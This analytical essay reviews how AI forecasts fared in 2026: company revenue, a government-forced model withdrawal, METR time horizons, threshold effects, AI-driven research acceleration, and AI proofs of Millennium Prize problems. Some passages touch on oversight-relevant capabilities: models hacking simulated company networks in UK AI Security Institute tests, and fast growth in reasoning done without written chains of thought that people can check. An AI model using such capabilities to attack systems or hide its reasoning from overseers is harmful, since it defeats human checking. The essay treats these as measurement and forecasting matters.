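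Cotra's forecast for 2026 was better. Her median for the three companies in December was $110 billion, with a 60% chance of between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had already reached about $131 billion by the autumn. She also seems to have made an arithmetic error, since she describes her median as roughly a fivefold increase when it is only 3.6 times the 2025 figure. Five times would be about $152 billion. She was honest to give a range that included both a doubling and a ninefold increase, but a range that wide would not help a company decide how many data centres to build.

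OpenAI's growth also stopped suddenly this year. Its run rate rose by 50% between the second and third quarters, then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed a disappointing new model. Anthropic has warned investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with questions on revenue, benchmarks, public opinion and how much AI speeds up technical work, so there will soon be a second set of results to compare.

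### Why adoption is harder to forecast

Benchmark records are easy to extrapolate for several reasons. A record can't fall, because it stands until a model beats it. Any company can raise it, so a disappointing model from OpenAI doesn't matter if Google's does well. Most tests also stay fixed, although OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, which makes the OSWorld forecast harder to judge.

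Revenue depends on millions of customers who can leave, and private companies choose when to disclose it. On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The company corrected the figure ten days later, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). The 2025 survey asked for "publicly reported" revenue, so a question with the same wording that closed at the end of September 2026 could have resolved $20 billion too high.

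The companies don't count revenue the same way either. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Anthropic's run rate is 28 days of usage fees times 13, plus a month of subscriptions times 12, so one busy month can raise it a lot. Definitions are even looser for the industry as a whole. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) found published estimates of the AI market ranging from $37 billion to nearly $1.5 trillion, depending on what they included.

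Messy data can't be the whole explanation, though. Epoch AI's growth curves explain 98% to 99% of the variation in past revenue. Even with such a close fit, forecasts can be far off when growth is this fast. Someone who expects revenue to triple every year will be more than a third too low after one year if it grows 4.8 times a year instead, and about 60% too low after two.

You and Bye suggest that growth may come in bursts, when models become good enough for a new kind of work. ChatGPT was one such case. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and reached an annualised $1 billion in 2023, after which its growth slowed. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have reached a similar point with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If growth does come in bursts, forecasters need to know how good a model must be before customers will pay for it, and they can't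 learn that from past revenue.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Governments can change how people use AI even faster than customers can. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare described that October. The models did not return until 1 July. Their abilities did not change during those 19 days, so no forecast of benchmark scores would have helped the people who relied on the models.

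The usual revenue figures barely show the episode, so a forecaster could have predicted them exactly without anticipating the withdrawal. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May, according to the company's announcement quoted by Willison (2026), and reached a reported $65 billion by the end of July.

The main AI forecasting exercises leave little room for such an event. AI Digest's 2026 survey does not list government action among its topics. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of when AI will reach major milestones, explains in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The group had previously not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention, and some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. Now that the assumption is explicit, readers can at least see that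 they need to estimate the chance of intervention themselves.

State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, includes predictions about policy. For 2026, it predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order against state AI laws, and it later marked this prediction as partly correct. The prediction concerned a dispute over who may regulate AI, and it gave little indication of whether the federal government would take a particular model away from its users.

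Base rates are also hard to find. A government can act on a single day, for reasons it keeps secret, and officials have had powerful AI models to regulate for only a few years. Similar cases might include export bans on other technologies, product recalls and court orders against websites, but their rates would differ greatly from one another.

A broad question could still have covered the withdrawal, even if nobody had thought of export controls. For example, in January 2026 a platform could have asked whether a government order would lead any leading AI company to withdraw a released model for at least a week that year. Even a rough answer would have been useful. If a business loses $100,000 a day without its AI model, a 5% chance of a 20-day withdrawal means an average loss of $100,000, which may justify paying for a second supplier.

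## AI capability gains in 2026: trend breaks or threshold crossings?

Five weeks before the June 2026 withdrawal, one of Anthropic's models had surprised forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring LEAP survey, the median expert expected the record 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May, METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 3 hours 6 minutes. Either the model had jumped ahead of the trend, or the panel had underestimated how fast the trend was rising.

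METR calculates a horizon by timing skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, running each model about six times per task, and fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success. METR more often quotes the 50% horizon, which is much longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

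### The panel used an old growth rate

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, so the median expert in effect assumed one doubling every seven months over the eight months to December. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reported the same average pace since 2019 and said the trend might have sped up since 2024.

Estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons had been falling. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 110 days. The table applies three of these rates to GPT-5's 25-minute horizon, which shows where the record should have been on 8 May, and to the 1.5-hour horizon of 20 April, which shows what the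 panel might have forecast.

| Doubling time | Expected on 8 May 2026 | Mythos's lead | Expected at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 1 hour 2 minutes | 11 months | 3.5 hours |
| 135 days (2025) | 1 hour 43 minutes | 4 months | 5.6 hours |
| 110 days (early 2026) | 2 hours 21 minutes | 1.5 months | 7.5 hours |

On the day the survey opened, the 2025 rate implied a record of about 94 minutes, and the actual record was 90. So the trend was intact, and a panel that extended it would have said between five and six hours. Mythos then came in about four months ahead of that line. The panel's error was mostly one of speed, with a modest jump on top. (The calculation starts from a single model, and METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a mistake in its method, so the lead could easily be two months shorter or longer.)

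Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. According to a commenter on tdo's post, *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter thought GPT-5's result was strong evidence against the scenario, and the horizon did not reach four hours that year. If it kept growing at the 2025 rate after Mythos, it passed four hours around the end of June 2026, about six months later than the scenario predicted.

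*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, the update finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This matches the tenfold yearly growth estimated at the start of the year. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but so far it hasn't.

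If the working-week horizon is measured at METR's usual 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is still about 5.5 times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, the record horizon at 80% success is now around seven hours. This conversion is rough, but the result is twice the panel's forecast for the end of the year. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030.

### Measurements that are getting worse

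Knowing the right trend did not guarantee a good forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours (40 hours is about a working week). The record was then about five hours, so she was assuming a doubling roughly every five months. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By March she had raised her guess to over 100 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). She may have over-corrected, but METR's tasks have changed too much since then to be sure.

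The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks took people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, a few lucky or unlucky runs can change its estimated horizon a lot. When METR added Mythos, it also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

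METR doesn't measure every model. As of the May update, it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks. The answer to a question about the longest horizon METR has recorded therefore depends partly on which models METR has measured by then.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times are all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low. Because such an error would shift all the models together, it would affect estimates of whether AI can do a day's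 work much more than estimates of how fast it is improving.

Equal multiples may also not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models had passed 30 minutes by 2025, so the easier range can't explain the fast growth since then and, if anything, makes the later gains more impressive.

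### How steady progress produces sudden success

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish 60% of the time. The next table shows a model whose error rate halves at regular intervals.

| Error rate per step | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
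| 10% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 8% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 28% | 0.0003% |
| 1.25% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 0.63% | 73% | 4% |
| 0.31% | 86% | 21% |

The first column shows no sudden change. But someone who tested only the 50-step task would see failure, then a few successes, then a model that usually succeeds. If they tested only the 500-step task, they would see almost no successes for four halvings and might conclude that the model was not improving.

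The same arithmetic can explain why horizons grow exponentially. If the error rate per step is *e*, the longest task a model finishes half the time has about 0.69/*e* steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

If GPT-5 had a constant error rate, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but it was 5.5 times. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models can also notice and fix their mistakes. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks will therefore rise more smoothly than success on any one of them, and forecasters who extrapolate the benchmark may still be surprised by progress on the particular task they care about.

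Researchers had argued about this effect for years under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of the paper's examples, language models were almost useless at multi-digit arithmetic until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply.

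Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. An arithmetic answer usually counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right 3% of the time, while at 90% per digit it will be right 59% of the time. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

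This explained the curves well, but the abilities were still just as abrupt for the people affected by them, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit fails however the model is scored. Changing the score also doesn't always remove the threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that, even with smooth scoring, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

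Researchers have had some success in predicting where such thresholds lie. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. It averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which rises steadily even while the success rate is close to zero. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that the threshold appears earlier when small models get extra training on a task. This sometimes made it possible to predict whether a model without that training, but with up to four times as much computing power, would pass the threshold. At the rate computing power has grown in recent years, a fourfold increase gives perhaps a year's warning or less, and the method requires access to the models.

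### ARC-AGI-3 and the simulated networks

Scores on two tests changed faster in 2026 than the time horizon did. One of the tests was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every puzzle and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

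The 50-step arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much of this was a threshold effect. If a score is treated as the chance of getting through a chain of steps, going from 1% to 70.3% requires the error rate per step to fall about thirteenfold, or 3.7 halvings in eight months, however many steps there are. If the error rate had halved every 3.6 months, in line with the time-horizon trend, the score would have risen from 1% to about 37%. So a forecaster who understood thresholds should have expected a dramatic rise in 2026, but probably a smaller one than happened. I wouldn't rely much on the difference between 37% and 70%, because ARC-AGI-3 scores are not simple success rates, developers put extra effort into famous tests, and the gap between the two setups is almost as large, at 30 points.

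The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model beat one for the first time, a small network with weak defences. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. However, a setup error had given the two newer models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network.

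A record of complete failure followed by complete success contains very little information about what happened in between, even though it looks like a jump. A model that fails all ten of its attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. Distinguishing a threshold crossing from a trend break requires knowing how far the earlier models got before they failed.

It is unclear whether any of the main forecasting panels asked about either test in advance. The closest published forecast is probably the LEAP panel's 14% for hard programming problems on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. The median expert expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected.

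But the latest edition of that test had only 15 hard problems. As a commenter on the institute's post pointed out, GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them. The experts' forecast was still much too low, but the jump was four more problems than any single earlier model had solved, and two more than all the earlier models combined.

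### How big a jump has to be to count

The best-known base rate for discontinuities comes from AI Impacts' study of past technologies, which found ten jumps that each equaled a century or more of progress across 38 trends. They include the steamship Great Eastern, the first transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

The yearly rate depends on how long each trend ran. If they averaged a century each, which is only a guess, ten jumps in 3,800 years of data would be about 0.26% a year for each trend. At that rate, someone following 50 unrelated AI measures would see one such jump every seven or eight years. The true rate for ordinary technologies should be lower, since the study's figures are a loose upper bound.

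The bigger problem is measuring discontinuities in years of progress. If ships normally take decades to double in size, a ship twice as large as expected is decades ahead. Time horizons double about every four months, so a model with twice the expected horizon is only four months ahead. To be ten years ahead, it would need a horizon 2³⁰ times as long as expected, or about a billion times. For a century, the factor would be 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. A very large discontinuity in AI time horizons, measured in years, is therefore practically impossible, and we can't use the rate from steamships and bridges to estimate how often the smaller jumps that matter in such a fast-moving field will occur. A jump matters to a government or company if it happens faster than they can respond, and arriving four months early may be enough for that.

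By this standard, Mythos was a small jump. A better candidate for a trend break is how well models reason without writing anything down. Most recent models work through hard problems in text before they answer, which also lets people check their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can do without that step, based on the time a person would need for it. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this time horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra reached about 30 minutes in 2026, at least three years early.

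The UK AI Security Institute also estimated a horizon of 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems. The figure is uncertain because the tests include too few long tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. But even a horizon half as long would far exceed a forecast made only months before.

### Whether progress is speeding up

AI capability can jump once and then grow at its earlier pace, or the pace itself can rise. If one model arrives four months ahead of the trend and growth then continues as before, progress stays four months ahead. If the pace doubles, its lead over the old trend grows by a year every year.

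*AI capabilities progress has sped up* (Epoch AI, 2025) presents evidence of a faster pace. The best models' scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The time-horizon figures fit this, as the doubling time fell from about 210 days to 135 and then to about 110.

The strongest evidence of a further increase comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at the company had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to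 build better AI.) The earlier period falls almost entirely after Epoch AI's turning point, so this would be a second acceleration.

The conclusion depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could describe the year as a single step at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. With the unreleased models included, the later points lie on a steeper line.

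Few people had predicted this. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

METR also concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

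Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take an enormous increase in researchers' productivity, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If each contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total. If methods already contribute two-thirds, they have to contribute 2.5 times as much.

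Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so making discoveries three times as fast requires nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. A different exponent could make the required labour much lower or higher.

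By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company saw no significant speed-up from AI even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. Six weeks later, in an interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

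The difference may lie in the two companies or in their indices. An index has no natural unit, so whether progress on it looks steady or accelerating depends partly on how much harder each additional point is to gain. Fithian found the same problem in time horizons, even though they are measured in hours and minutes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) poses a more direct challenge, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their employees give to AI. At 80% success, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implied.

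Part of the gap probably comes from tasks that nobody could complete as written. Suppose 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible. A model must then succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If its chance of success falls with task length as gradually as GPT-5's did, this higher requirement makes the horizon about 5.5 times shorter. That still leaves a sixfold gap at OpenAI. Naam's comparison also uses horizons he inferred from Epoch AI's index, since METR had not measured the models directly.

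METR's own results agree with Naam's, though. Its November update added tasks that depend on judgement, including designing an AI evaluation that METR could use. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar", but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend. These tasks matter most for whether AI can take over research, so the fastest-growing measures may be a poor guide to when that happens.

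In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about a larger acceleration, in which any two years before 2029 would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this tripling of the pace a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Their forecasts were 20.5% and 18% if AI were to outperform people on month-long research projects, so that result would remove most of the disagreement. The doubling that METR estimates at Anthropic is smaller and covers one year at one company, but someone who had given 8% should now probably give a higher probability.

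Safety assessments also depend on these rates. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it assumed the trend would not break when judging the risk from the next six months of development. Over six months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 1.8-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.2-fold. A company that planned around the older rate could therefore be unprepared for its next model even if the newer trend held.

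## The Riemann hypothesis, proved years before forecasters expected

Forecasters have no trend to extend for a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, as they do for time horizons, and partial results may reveal little about how close a proof is. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven such problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved one of them. AI then produced solutions to two more in under eleven weeks.

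The second of these was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It says that the zeros of a certain function, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out, all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independently written programs had accepted it.

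### What forecasters expected

In 2025 the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2030. The median expert said 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040.

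In November 2025, the Metaculus page for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) showed a 38% chance that AI would solve the next problem, along with dates that users had forecast in related questions. The later forecasts in the table come from Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

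| Date | Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | LEAP experts and superforecasters | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | About 20% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 61 people | Next Millennium problem solved | September 2031 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 people | Riemann hypothesis solved | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis solved | 2040s |
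| 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Another Millennium problem solved by the end of the year | 10% |
| Just before 20 November 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis solved | About 2035 |

Specialists were no bolder. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

The Metaculus crowd expected the proof somewhat earlier than the published dates suggest. Mowshowitz points out that many users enter a forecast and don't return to it, so some of the entries behind the 2035 figure were probably months old. Giving recent forecasts extra weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If 40% of the weight still belonged to old forecasts that put the proof after 2035, five-sixths of the remaining weight would have to be on earlier dates for the overall median to be 2035. The users who kept their forecasts current would then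 have expected the proof well before 2035. Even so, Mowshowitz doubts that their real forecast was anywhere near 2026.

The superforecasters' 10% holds up best, although it covered every Millennium problem still open, not just the Riemann hypothesis.

### What a 2035 median means for the next 40 days

When asked about a proof within a 40-day window, Claude put the probability at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

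To compare this with the crowd's forecast, suppose the chance of a proof is the same every year. In November 2026 the middle of 2035 was about 8.6 years away. If there is an even chance of a proof by then, the yearly rate is

ln 2 / 8.6 ≈ 8.1%.

Forty days is 0.11 of a year, so the chance of a proof in any 40 days is about 0.9%, or about 0.8% if the median date is the end of 2035. Claude's figure of 0.05% was roughly one-seventeenth as large. At that rate, it would take about 150 years to reach an even chance of a proof.

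By the same arithmetic, a median of 2045 in July implies a yearly rate of under 4%, so the crowd had more than doubled its estimate of that rate in four months. This was a real but modest response to the news, given that AI had solved a different Millennium problem in the meantime.

Much depends on the assumption of a constant rate, however. If the yearly chance instead starts at zero and rises steadily, a median in mid-2035 leaves only about 0.01% for the first 40 days, which is less than Claude's estimate. A forecaster could therefore have accepted both the crowd's date and Claude's number without contradiction. To know what a crowd thinks about next month, one needs the early part of its distribution as well as the median, and few forecasters take much care over that part.

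Claude reviewed its forecast and found several mistakes. The biggest was that it had not treated the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask whether someone will prove a 167-year-old conjecture in the next 40 days, and they are more likely to ask if they have heard something about a proof. Suppose the chance was 0.85% before anyone asked, and that such a question is twenty times as likely when a proof exists or is close. The odds then rise from 1 to 117 to about 1 to 6, a probability of 15%. The factor of twenty is invented, and it would be much smaller for a routine question on a forecasting site, where staff write questions about famous problems whether or not there is news.

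### A forecast built on the small print

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his answers to the panel's Millennium question in the interview published by the Forecasting Research Institute. He gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

Mayland began by asking what would count. AI would have "substantially assisted" if five specialists agreed that its part of the solution was original, important and probably impossible without it. He took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had recognised the solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) awards a prize only if the solution was published in a qualifying outlet at least two years earlier and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. To meet a deadline at the end of 2027, a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. Mayland considered the chance of that negligible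 and was pleased to find a detail that let him forecast such a low probability.

Mayland had less historical evidence to use, with only one solution in the 25 years since the prizes began. That suggests a rate of 4% a year, or 18% over five years, close to the panel's answer for 2030. Mayland thought this was too high because the problems are much older than the prizes. He estimated that the seven problems were about 100 years old on average, which makes one solution in 700 problem-years. With six problems still open, the rate is about 0.9% a year, or 4% over five years.

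Mayland went from there to 40% largely because of a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. He also reminded himself that problems people find extremely hard may not be as hard for AI, and that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. Hassabis's estimate was only a few months too early, although it was OpenAI that succeeded.

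Because of the two-year wait, a solution must be published by the end of 2028 to be recognized by the end of 2030. Mayland's 40% was therefore bolder than it looks, since it implied at least a 40% chance of a publishable solution within about three years. The panel's 20% is harder to interpret, because it meant at least a 20% chance of a solution by 2028 for anyone who knew about the wait, but a 20% chance by 2030 for anyone who didn't. Mayland suspected that the detailed rules had lowered some of the panel's answers.

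AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, fifteen months before the first deadline. Even so, the 2% forecast will almost certainly receive a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who foresaw the breakthrough but forecast 90% without reading the rules would score 0.81. These scores are fair, because the question was about the institute's decision. But they don't measure how badly the 2% misled anyone who read it as a forecast of what AI would be able to do by 2027.

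The same thing could happen with the 2030 deadline. The institute took seven years after publication to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved. Another seven-year wait would last until 2033.

| Forecast for 2030 | Brier if the institute decides in time | Brier if it decides later |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median superforecaster, 20.5% | 0.63 | 0.04 |

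If the institute is slow, the panel will beat Mayland on this question even though he had the better idea of what was coming.

### How long recognition may take

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), issued three days after OpenAI's proof, says that the problem "has apparently been settled" and describes the evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". It also predicts that getting from the announcement to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and argues that an unhurried evaluation is still valuable.

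The institute acknowledges that it wrote its rules when computer checking of proofs was far less developed. The two-year wait gives mathematicians time to find errors and to understand the argument. Checking for errors now takes hours. By late evening on the day of Alpöge's release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files without an error, and two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Understanding 17 million lines of code will take much longer. The two-year wait may not have started, because Alpöge published code instead of a conventional paper.

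Other forecasting questions have similar delays built in. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. Even after publication, the OpenAI proof might not qualify as the work of an AI "operating independently", because people at the company chose the problem, moved agents between problems and passed ideas from one group of agents to another. Traders on Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a tiny play-money market, look farsighted for giving a proof a 25% chance, but the rules require publication in a prestigious journal, so the market could still resolve as "no proof".

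Traders don't always read the rules as closely as Mayland did. In February 2026, the price of a contract on the next Millennium Prize being awarded before 2028 fell from 40% to 16% in a day, according to Octagon AI, a company that analyses prediction markets. Nobody had published an accepted solution by the end of 2025, so the two-year rule had already made an award before 2028 practically impossible, and even 16% was far too high. Octagon's explanation suggests that some traders had confused the prize with the Millennium Technology Prize, which a Finnish foundation awards every two years.

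### The warning signs

By the autumn of 2026, forecasters had plenty of evidence about when AI would solve the problems, as distinct from when the institute would declare them solved, although much of that evidence reached the public late.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI announces that a language model has resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture | Public |
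| August | Anthropic announces a result on the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis | Public |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a much stronger model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have fallen | Insiders |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces the proof | Public |
| 6 October | OpenAI announces the result that begins Alpöge's timeline of his proof | Public |
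| 16 November | Alpöge and Claude prove a generalised Riemann hypothesis | Insiders |
| 20 November | Alpöge announces the proof | Public |

Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on the line, and in August an unreleased version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. The result was easy to dismiss. Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

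Both were probably right about the techniques. Alpöge says his proof descends from a different argument, which the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem. How Claude got the August result was more useful evidence. An employee who was not a mathematician told it to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while the employee mostly sent encouragement. If a model could improve a decades-old line of research with so little expert help, nobody knew what it could do with a specialist guiding it.

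Claude at first doubted that it could make any progress. Anthropic suggests that Claude had learned from its training data that open problems are hard and AI is limited. This may also explain the 0.05% forecast, since a model trained on text about weaker models will tend to underestimate newer ones.

Much stronger evidence came in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The system ran about 10,000 AI agents at once and took 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by far the most important proof an AI model had found, if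 it survived further scrutiny.

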